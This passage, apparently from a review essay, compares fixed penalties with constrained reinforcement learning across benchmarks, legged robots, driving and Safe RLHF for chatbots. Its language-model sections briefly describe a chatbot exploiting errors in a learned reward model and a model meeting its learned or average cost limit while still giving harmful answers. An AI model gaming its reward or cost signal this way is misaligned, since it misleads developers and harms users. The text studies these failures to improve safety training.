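The effect is clearest on level 2. Under the strict rule, the PID method is safe on four of the eight tasks and the fixed penalty on three. The PID method's four failures exceed the budget by 0.2 to 1.5, while the fixed penalty's five failures have costs from 33.8 to 333. A small tolerance therefore makes the PID method safe on all eight tasks but leaves the fixed penalty at three.

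This pattern arises because a constrained algorithm that uses its full budget has an expected cost of exactly 25, so small random errors put its measured cost above 25 about half the time. A fixed-penalty agent isn't trained to meet a cost target, so its cost is rarely close enough to 25 for a small error to move it across the limit.

The tolerance also changes which method has the highest safe return in four of the 24 cases. On the first level of Point Goal, for example, FOCOPS earned a return of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, but PPO-Lagrangian won with 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. The tolerance does not affect the fixed penalty's only win, on the hardest level of Walker Pathway.

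Ray and colleagues allow for noise differently, accepting an algorithm if its average violation is "within noise of zero". They need this allowance because they calculate the violation separately for each run and count any run below the budget as zero violation. With a budget of 25, three runs with costs of 20, 25 and 30 have an average cost of 25 but an average violation of 1.7. An algorithm whose costs average out to the budget will therefore still tend to show a small violation, while an over-cautious one can score zero.

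A tolerance is appropriate when the budget is a round number chosen for a benchmark, but harder to defend when the budget is a legal or physical limit. In that case, the designer could give the constrained algorithm a slightly lower budget, such as 23, and accept a small loss of return.

### Budgets that do not bind

A budget tests safety only if an agent trained on reward alone would exceed it. In three of CRAX's 24 cases, ordinary PPO already meets the budget: the first two levels of Walker Pathway and the first level of Humanoid Height.

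In theory, such cases favour constraints, because a fixed penalty keeps pushing the agent to reduce a cost that is already acceptable. On the second level of Walker Pathway, PPO achieved a return of 10,434 at a cost of 21.8. The fixed penalty reduced the cost to 7.8 but also reduced the return to 5,121, which is a worse result if the extra safety was unnecessary.

In practice, PPO-Lagrangian also did worse than PPO there, with a return of 6,823. A designer who included a weight of zero in a penalty sweep would have chosen PPO and gotten a higher return than either PPO-Lagrangian or the fixed penalty. Plain PPO has the highest safe return in two of the 24 cases and the fixed penalty in one, so a sweep of weights 0 and 1 would have had the highest in three. P3O has the highest in eight, and FOCOPS is the only other constrained method in CRAX with more than three.

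Tasks where the reward-only agent already stays within the budget can also distort an average. Ray and colleagues divide each violation by that agent's excess over the budget, but when there is no excess, their formula divides by one millionth instead. An algorithm that exceeds the budget by 1 on such a task gets a violation score of one million, which would outweigh the results from every other task.

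The same budget can also be loose on one task and strict on another. CRAX uses a budget of 25 on every task, although its episodes last from 200 to 2,000 steps. To meet it, an agent's cost must be 44% lower than the reward-only agent's on the first level of Point Circle, and 98% lower on the second level of Humanoid Velocity. One penalty weight is unlikely to produce both reductions, so using a single budget across varied tasks favours methods that can adapt.

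Testing only one budget per task can hide how the ranking of methods and the apparent trade-off between safety and reward change with the budget. In the sweep by Spoor and colleagues, learned multipliers had a much clearer advantage at a budget of 25 than at 400. Wagner and colleagues repeated their experiments with a budget of 15 instead of zero. On the easier tasks, the constrained baselines used the extra allowance and became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, their rewards rose modestly.

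### How many seeds?

Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the first level of all eight tasks to see how quickly the results stabilize as seeds are added. They calculated 95% confidence intervals for return and cost and expressed half the width of each interval as a percentage of the mean. Averaged over tasks and methods, this figure was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

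If two independent means are similar in size and each is uncertain by 22%, the difference between them is uncertain by about 31% of either mean. With three seeds, that figure is about 57%. Gao and colleagues and Ray and colleagues used three seeds, and Wagner and colleagues used five, so modest differences between methods in these papers could easily be due to chance.

Small samples can also look more reliable than they are. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

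Adding seeds after the fifth narrows the 95% confidence interval by a small number of percentage points but a large proportion. For normally distributed results, half the interval's width is about 2.5 standard deviations with three seeds, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten, so going from five seeds to ten narrows the interval by about 40%.

Even ten seeds are not enough on some tasks. The figure was about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway, compared with 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle. This affects the 11 cases where the fixed penalty and PPO-Lagrangian were both feasible. Tomilin and colleagues give ten-seed figures for the tasks in six of these cases. The next table applies these figures to all three levels as a rough guide.

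| Case | Fixed penalty | PPO-Lagrangian | Larger than the uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, level 1 | 27.1 | 34.3 | Yes |
| Point Circle, level 2 | 82.8 | 64.5 | Yes |
| Spider Lift, level 1 | 8.6 | 15.5 | Yes |
| Walker Pathway, level 1 | 7,164 | 8,974 | No |
| Walker Pathway, level 2 | 5,121 | 6,823 | No |
| Walker Pathway, level 3 | 4,303 | 2,076 | Yes |

Each method has two clear wins. The seven-to-four lead for PPO-Lagrangian is therefore weak evidence that it earns more when both methods are safe.

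Using few seeds favours whichever method had more settings to choose from, whether it uses penalties or constraints. If seven penalty weights are equally good and a researcher tests each with five seeds, the one with the highest score will appear about 10% better than it really is, at the average level of noise in CRAX. The same thing happens with seven multiplier step sizes. Researchers can correct for this by training new agents with fresh seeds at the chosen setting, as Spoor and colleagues did for their constant weights.

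### When to measure cost

Most published tables report cost only at the end of training. Wagner and colleagues justify this by assuming that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting, where violations do no harm.

Tomilin and colleagues also measured violations during training, for four constrained methods on the first level of each task. Their measure is the average amount by which cost exceeds the budget over all of training, divided by the budget. A score of 0.5 means cost exceeded the budget by an average of 12.5. They also scored how early each method reached a high return. A method that performed at the best final level throughout training would score 1.

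P3O learned fastest on average, with a score of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for the PID method. It also had the highest violation score on every task except Point Circle. A table of final results includes P3O's full return but not these violations.

The two Lagrangian methods also look more alike at the end of training than during it. On every task where either method violated the budget, the PID method violated it less than PPO-Lagrangian did. All four methods had noticeable violations on Point Push and Point Circle.

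Reporting only final cost probably puts the fixed penalty at a disadvantage, because the penalty discourages unsafe behaviour from the first step. But without its training scores, we can't tell whether it led to fewer violations.

The choice of measure would also affect the answer. Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate, which counts every unsafe event, to measures that count only costs above the budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and a constrained agent has a cost of 25 throughout training, while a fixed-penalty agent has a cost of 100 for the first tenth of training and 5 for the rest. The penalty agent causes fewer unsafe events in total, because its average cost is 14.5. But its violation score on Tomilin and colleagues' measure is 0.3, while the constrained agent's is zero.

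Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, cost rate, can be the same for a run whose costs swing wildly and one whose costs are steady, and that averaging over a long run can hide a dangerous start. A low cost rate also means little if the agent earns little return. On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate was 22% of the reward-only agent's, but its average return was zero.

Belouadah and colleagues propose three further measures: how quickly an agent gets back within the budget, how much reward it keeps while doing so, and how often it breaks the limit. These are useful for studying recovery, which CSPO is designed to improve. However, the frequency of violations does not reflect their size, so a cost of 26 counts the same as a cost of 260.

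### A fairer comparison

The following protocol would remove most of these biases.

1. **Use the same program for both methods.** The fixed penalty can be the Lagrangian method with a multiplier step size of zero. Shared settings need equal attention, since lowering PPO's clip range can triple a constrained agent's return.
2. **Choose several budgets for each task.** They could be 75%, 50% and 25% of the reward-only agent's cost, so that all of them bind. A budget that no method can meet should be reported separately.
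3. **Give both methods the same number of tuning runs.** Failed runs count towards the total. The penalty sweep should include a weight of zero, and both searches should be free to choose each new setting in light of earlier results.
4. **Train new agents at the chosen settings.** Ten fresh seeds are a reasonable minimum, with more on tasks where results vary widely. The report should give the share of seeds within the budget as well as the average cost.
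5. **Fix the scoring rule in advance.** This includes any tolerance for near misses.
6. **Count unsafe events throughout training.** The total should include the tuning runs, and the report should give both the cost rate and the excess over the budget.

This is feasible in a fast simulator. Each method needs 35 tuning runs and ten fresh seeds at each of three budgets, or 65 runs per task. At 13 minutes per run, the time PPO took on Reacher Reach, both methods together would take about 28 hours per task. All eight tasks at one level of difficulty would take between nine and ten days on a single H100. Tomilin and colleagues' full evaluation took two weeks.

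The results should include a graph of return against cost for each method, with one point for every penalty weight or cost budget. This allows comparison at equal cost even when neither method lands exactly on a budget. If the two curves coincide, the advantage of the Lagrangian method is that its learned multiplier finds the right point with less searching. If the Lagrangian curve is higher, changing the weight during training leads to better policies. If the penalty curve is higher, a designer who uses the Lagrangian method gives up return to avoid searching for a weight.

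## Do the findings hold for robots, driving and language models?

Engineers who need a working robot have more reason to tune a penalty than researchers who need a baseline for a benchmark. Applied comparisons also involve difficulties that most benchmarks leave out. A walking robot may have to respect a dozen limits at once, and how far a chatbot's answer violates a limit has to be estimated by a model trained on people's opinions.

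### A speed limit for a robot's joints

In *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) trained ANYmal C, a four-legged robot, to walk over flat ground in simulation. No joint was supposed to turn faster than 6 radians per second, and the cost budget was zero. Two of their five tuning runs for PPO-Lagrangian had a multiplier step size of zero, so those runs used a fixed penalty in the same program as the runs that learned the multiplier.

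The next table shows the main results. N-P3O is a version of P3O that rescales the cost advantages to a standard range. The PPO-Lagrangian program applies ln(1 + eˣ) to its weights to keep them positive, and the table gives the converted weights.

| Method | Setting | Return | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | None | 24.96 | 533.44 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, constant weight | 0.47 | 1.81 | 0.06 |
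| PPO-Lagrangian, constant weight | 0.20 | 25.05 | 4.42 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, learned | Starts at 0.69 | 1.69 | 0.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, learned | Starts at 0.22 | 23.70 | 1.08 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, learned | Starts at 0.24 | 23.68 | 0.99 |
| P3O | κ = 1 | 25.23 | 61.84 |
| P3O | κ = 10 | 25.19 | 5.16 |
| P3O | κ = 30 | 24.88 | 2.95 |
| P3O | κ = 60 | 24.71 | 1.28 |
| P3O | κ = 120 | 24.13 | 0.96 |
| N-P3O | κ = 1 | 24.13 | 0.49 |

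The learned multiplier worked only after the researchers had found a good starting value. Their first run started at 0.69, and the robot got almost no reward. They then tried two constant weights, found that 0.20 gave a good walk with few violations, and started the last two runs just above it. Since the budget was zero, the multiplier could only rise from there. Those runs cut the violations from 4.42 to about 1 and lowered the return by about 5%. A constant weight of 0.25 or 0.3 might have done as well, but the researchers did not test one.

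The results for FOCOPS are similar. The return of 22.65 with 15.8 violations in the paper's summary of final results comes from a run with a constant weight of 0.1. When the researchers let the weight rise from 0.1 to at most 0.2, the return fell to 2.5.

A budget of zero also removes most of the difference between P3O and a fixed penalty. A robot's cost can't be below zero, so P3O's penalty is κ times the cost, except when the algorithm predicts a cost of zero or less. The five P3O runs can therefore be read as a penalty sweep over a 120-fold range of κ. From the lowest κ to the highest, violations fell by 98% and return fell by 4%.

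N-P3O learned to walk with a weight of 1, while PPO-Lagrangian failed with a constant weight of 0.47. This is odd because both rescale the cost advantages. One possible reason is that rescaling keeps the cost signal at full strength even when violations have almost disappeared. PPO-Lagrangian keeps penalising a robot that has stopped moving, whereas N-P3O's penalty switches off once the predicted cost reaches zero, so the robot is free to try walking again.

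### The same comparison on hardware

Lee and colleagues then trained a robot with wheels on its legs to cross rough terrain, and tested the result on the real robot. They trained the constrained controller with N-P3O and the baseline with PPO plus seven penalty terms for jerky commands, excessive joint torque, speed and angle, and unwanted contact. They write that choosing penalty weights often takes a lot of trial and error, but they don't say how many settings they tried for this baseline.

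The limits were 6 radians per second and 75 newton-metres of torque, well below the roughly 8 and 100 that the motors can reach. In one test, the robot drove over a block 20 cm high. The constrained controller slowed down before the drop, briefly exceeded the speed limit twice and stayed within the torque limit. The penalised controller sped up and broke the limits far more. In the other test, the robot stepped sideways as fast as it could. The constrained controller took longer, slower strides and again had fewer speed violations. Its average tracking error was 0.276 m/s, compared with 0.296 m/s for the penalised controller, a difference well within the spread of either result.

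This is evidence that the constrained controller was safer without performing worse. It is weaker evidence about penalty weights, because the two controllers learned from different signals. The penalty on joint speed was 0.1 times the square of the excess, so a joint that turned 0.1 radians per second too fast reduced the reward by only 0.001, while following commands could add up to 2. The constrained controller received a cost of 1 for any excess, however small. In simulation, switching N-P3O from this yes-or-no cost to a squared one raised violations from 0.53 to 2.77 per episode. Some of the baseline's violations may therefore be due to the shape of its penalty.

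The constrained method needs a second network to predict cost, which made each round of training take about 13% longer. The extra time is worthwhile if the method saves even one tuning run.

### Moving a controller to another robot

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) probably used the most carefully tuned penalties in this literature, in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*. Their reward-only baseline had 12 weighted terms, taken from earlier work and adjusted at length for Raibo, a four-legged robot, until the robot walked well and respected its physical limits. They say such tuning often takes several months. Their own method used a modified version of IPO, kept three reward terms and turned the other requirements into 11 constraints.

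On Raibo, the constrained and penalised controllers performed about equally well. With the same form of reward for following commands, the constrained controller had a tracking error of 0.367 and the penalised one 0.359, and they used similar torque. Months of tuning can evidently produce a penalty that matches a constrained algorithm.

The difference appeared when the researchers applied both set-ups to a simulated Anymal C, which is twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs. They kept all the weights the same except the one on the torque term, which was automatically adjusted for mass. The penalised robot followed commands poorly and held its legs far from their normal position, because several penalty terms had very different sizes on the new body. The constrained robot did much better, although its error also rose by about half, from 0.367 to 0.547. Kim and colleagues did not retune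 the penalties for the second robot, so the experiment shows that the weights don't transfer but not how much work retuning them would take.

They then trained controllers for seven robots weighing between 11 and 135 kg. They changed only one reward weight between robots, though it ranged from 0.001 to 0.03, and adjusted some limits to suit each robot's size, such as how high it should lift its feet. These limits are easier to set than reward weights, because an engineer can work out many of them from the robot's dimensions.

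In a small example from Kim and colleagues, a robot that already moved forwards had to stop bumping its body, stop sliding its feet and trot. Adjusting penalties one at a time took nine runs. Using constraints took three, one for each requirement, and gave slightly better results. The penalty search started each weight low and mostly changed it by factors of 100. Starting every weight at 10,000 would have cut the search to four runs, but an engineer would only know that in hindsight. More importantly, the last penalty, for the trot, increased the sliding that an earlier one had reduced. Ramirez and colleagues argue more generally that when there are several requirements, designers have to choose the coefficients jointly.

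The researchers recorded the real Raibo robot walking outdoors for about 25 minutes. The measured costs for joint angle, speed and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, against limits of 0.025. The constraints therefore held when the controller moved from simulation to hardware, but the researchers give no matching figures for the penalised controller, so the recording doesn't show that penalties would have failed.

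Kim and colleagues varied two of the constrained algorithm's own settings by a factor of ten in each direction. The robot stayed within most limits throughout, but at two of the values tested, its unwanted sideways and vertical movement reached about 0.45, over a limit of 0.35. One pair of values worked for all seven robots.

Enforcing constraints too strictly can also prevent learning. *CaT* (2024) trains a four-legged robot by turning each violation into a chance of losing future reward. When the researchers instead ended the episode at the first violation, the robot learned nothing. They suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so its episodes ended before it could receive useful feedback. A penalty weight that is too high causes a similar problem.

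### Robots that follow instructions

Newer robots often run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains such models with a learned multiplier and argues that a fixed penalty makes the trade-off too sensitive to the penalty's weight. In the training algorithm, GRPO, the model attempts a task several times, and each attempt is scored by how many standard deviations it is above or below the group's average.

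Suppose a robot makes four attempts that cover every combination of success (a reward of 1 or 0) and safety (a cost of 0 or 10). With a penalty weight of 1, the combined scores are 1, 0, −9 and −10. After GRPO rescales them, safety raises the score by 2 standard deviations and success by only 0.2, so the robot learns little about the task. *SafeDojo* instead rescales reward and cost separately, so that success and safety each make a difference of 2 standard deviations, and then applies the multiplier.

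This is a good reason to rescale separately but not to learn the multiplier, because a constant weight applied after the rescaling would have the same advantage. An experiment that compares the full method with an ordinary penalised reward therefore changes both the rescaling and the way the weight is set.

### Driving in different traffic

The evidence from driving mostly concerns whether one set of reward weights suits different conditions. Kamran, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Perspective on Safe Automated Driving for Different Traffic Dynamics*, studied a car merging into traffic. They found that a reward engineered for one kind of traffic might not give the best behaviour when other drivers become more or less willing to make room. Constrained algorithms stayed safe and efficient across the different conditions without retuning the reward.

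For example, suppose the car loses 100 points for a collision and, when other drivers are cooperative, saves 1 point by merging now instead of waiting for the next gap. It should then accept a collision risk of up to 1%. If uncooperative drivers make waiting lose ten times as many points, the car should accept a risk of up to 10% under the same penalty. A limit on collisions would make it wait longer instead. But if a multiplier enforces that limit, the car has to train in the new traffic, because the multiplier stops changing when training ends.

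Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025) applied a Lagrangian method to lane keeping in *CRLLK*. The car earned reward for distance travelled and had separate multipliers for leaving its lane and for collisions. It travelled further than cars trained with traditional RL, with fewer lane deviations and collisions. The researchers also demonstrated it in the real world. If the baseline's reward contained the same terms, the weights alone cannot explain this result, and the baseline must also have missed the best policy for its own objective, as some of the benchmark agents did.

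Neither paper supports its case with an extensive penalty search. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* did at least run the random search over 50 pairs of weights described earlier. It chose the pair with the fewest violations, excluding any that made the car stop changing lanes altogether. That is a sensible way to choose a safe baseline, but it selects a slow one if the safest cars in the search are slow.

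### Learning reward and cost from human judgements

A chatbot's surroundings don't produce a reward or a cost, so developers have to learn both from people. In the procedure of Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers compared answers to the same prompt. They ranked each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked every answer as safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. A neural network called the reward model then learned to give each answer a helpfulness score R, such that:

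probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

If one answer scores one point higher than another, 73% of people should prefer it. A second network, the cost model, learned from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, except that it gives higher scores to more harmful answers. It also learned to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. Training a chatbot on scores like these is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

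The resulting cost is much less certain than a count of the steps an agent spends in a hazard. The crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only about 67% of the time. A combined cost model, tested on held-out answers from all three rounds of the project, ranked 70% of pairs correctly and classified 86% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe.

The constraint also limits only the average cost, so a model can satisfy it and still give harmful answers. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost below zero, but found this hard to enforce with RL and limited the average instead. If nine answers have a cost of −2 and one harmful answer has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero. Later methods are designed to be stricter. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the model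 is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### Constant weights for language models

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues for replacing the Lagrangian method with what it calls a fixed penalty. This penalty has the same form as P3O's, with a constant κ, and is zero when the model is within the budget, so the method drops the adaptive multiplier but keeps the constraint.

A short argument shows why this can work. Let R* be the return of the best model that meets the budget. That model pays no penalty, so the model with the highest penalised score must satisfy:

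return − κ × excess cost ≥ R*

Its return is then at least R*, and its excess cost is at most (return − R*) / κ. If no model's return can exceed R* by more than 10 points, a κ of 100 keeps the excess cost to at most 0.1. Unlike an ordinary fixed penalty, κ can simply be set high, as long as training still works.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained a newer model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, on the human judgements from *Safe RLHF*. They compared their method with PPO, Safe RLHF and another method that learns its constraint, but not with a constant weight. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers. Safe RLHF won 79% of comparisons on helpfulness and 77% on harmlessness, compared with 73% and 61% for PPO.

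However, PPO's average cost was already −0.57. If PPO trained on helpfulness alone and the limit was zero, as elsewhere in the paper, then PPO met the limit without a penalty, and a learned multiplier should have had little effect. Yet Safe RLHF reached a cost of −2.97 and a higher reward than PPO (4.05 against 2.78), so something other than the constraint must account for part of the gap.

In the most direct test of constant weights, an older study, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a 2023 chatbot based on Meta's first LLaMA model, either with a learned multiplier or with one of seven constant weights (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100). GPT-4 compared each resulting model's answers with those of the original. Weights of 5 and above made the answers more harmless but less helpful, and weights of 0.5 and below did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the learned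 multiplier outperformed them.

This sweep was reasonable by the standards of the field, since neighbouring weights between 0.5 and 10 differ by a factor of at most 2.5. If the result holds, the advantage comes from changing the weight during training, not merely from finding the right one. The result could still be wrong because fine-tuning outcomes vary by chance, so each weight needs several runs. The models also trained on learned reward and cost scores, not on GPT-4's verdicts, so GPT-4 can rate a model higher even when its trade-off between those scores is no better.

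The headline result of *Safe RLHF* is more impressive but is weaker evidence about the effect of multipliers, because no model with a constant weight went through the same training. The share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5% over three rounds of training. Each round used new human judgements and newly trained reward and cost models, and the last two added prompts from researchers who had deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers.

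### Limits on the reward itself

A chatbot can also exploit errors in a learned reward model, so that pushing its reward past a certain score makes its answers worse. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a method to prevent this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implements it. The method raises the reward only up to that score, while keeping the chatbot as close as possible to the original model. The reward is therefore the constraint rather than the objective, as it was for the simulated Minitaur.

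Ordinary RLHF handles the same problem with a fixed penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. The constraint replaces the penalty's weight with a target score, but someone has to find that target. To find it, the researchers behind the re-implementation first trained models to maximise the reward without restraint and compared the results with scores from a more trusted "gold" model. The constrained run therefore requires at least one earlier exploratory run, as well as the gold model's scores.

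Such runs matter more for language models than for small simulated robots, because each new penalty weight requires fine-tuning a large network again. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* avoids this by keeping the model frozen and applying the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates an answer.

### Meeting the wrong limit

A wrong cost model worsens results with both a constant weight and a learned multiplier. The failure can be particularly misleading with a constrained algorithm, which may meet its limit according to the cost model while exceeding the real limit.

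Li and colleagues measured this on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where the true cost is known. They simulated human judgements from the true cost, trained a cost model like the one in *Safe RLHF*, and used it with PPO-Lagrangian. The cost limit was zero in the learned model's units.

| Task | True budget | Learned cost, standard model | True cost, standard model | True cost, Li and colleagues' model | True cost, PPO-Lagrangian given the real costs |
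|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 0.1 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 20.7 |
| Push | 35 | 1.6 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Button | 40 | −0.5 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 38.3 |

With the standard cost model, the agents met or nearly met the learned limit but exceeded the true budget by 20% to 35%. Li and colleagues explain that a model trained on rankings learns which episodes are worse but not how much worse. If nine episodes have a cost of 10 and one has a cost of 200, the average is 29, which exceeds a budget of 25. A cost model can rank all ten correctly and still score the nine at −1 and the bad one at 3, for an average of −0.6. Their remedy pushes the scores of unsafe episodes further above zero.

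Checking the cost model's accuracy would not have exposed the problem. On the button task, the standard model was right 82% of the time, compared with 80% for the paper's model.

A designer who measures real violations can notice that the agent is unsafe and respond by raising a fixed penalty's weight or tightening a constrained algorithm's limit. Li and colleagues tested tighter limits on the goal task, training the standard method with budgets of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. The true cost fell, but the trade-off between return and cost was worse than with their own model. A budget in learned units also loses much of its appeal, because nobody knows in advance how many harmful answers a limit of −0.5 would allow, so the designer has to find the right limit by trial and error, as with a penalty weight.
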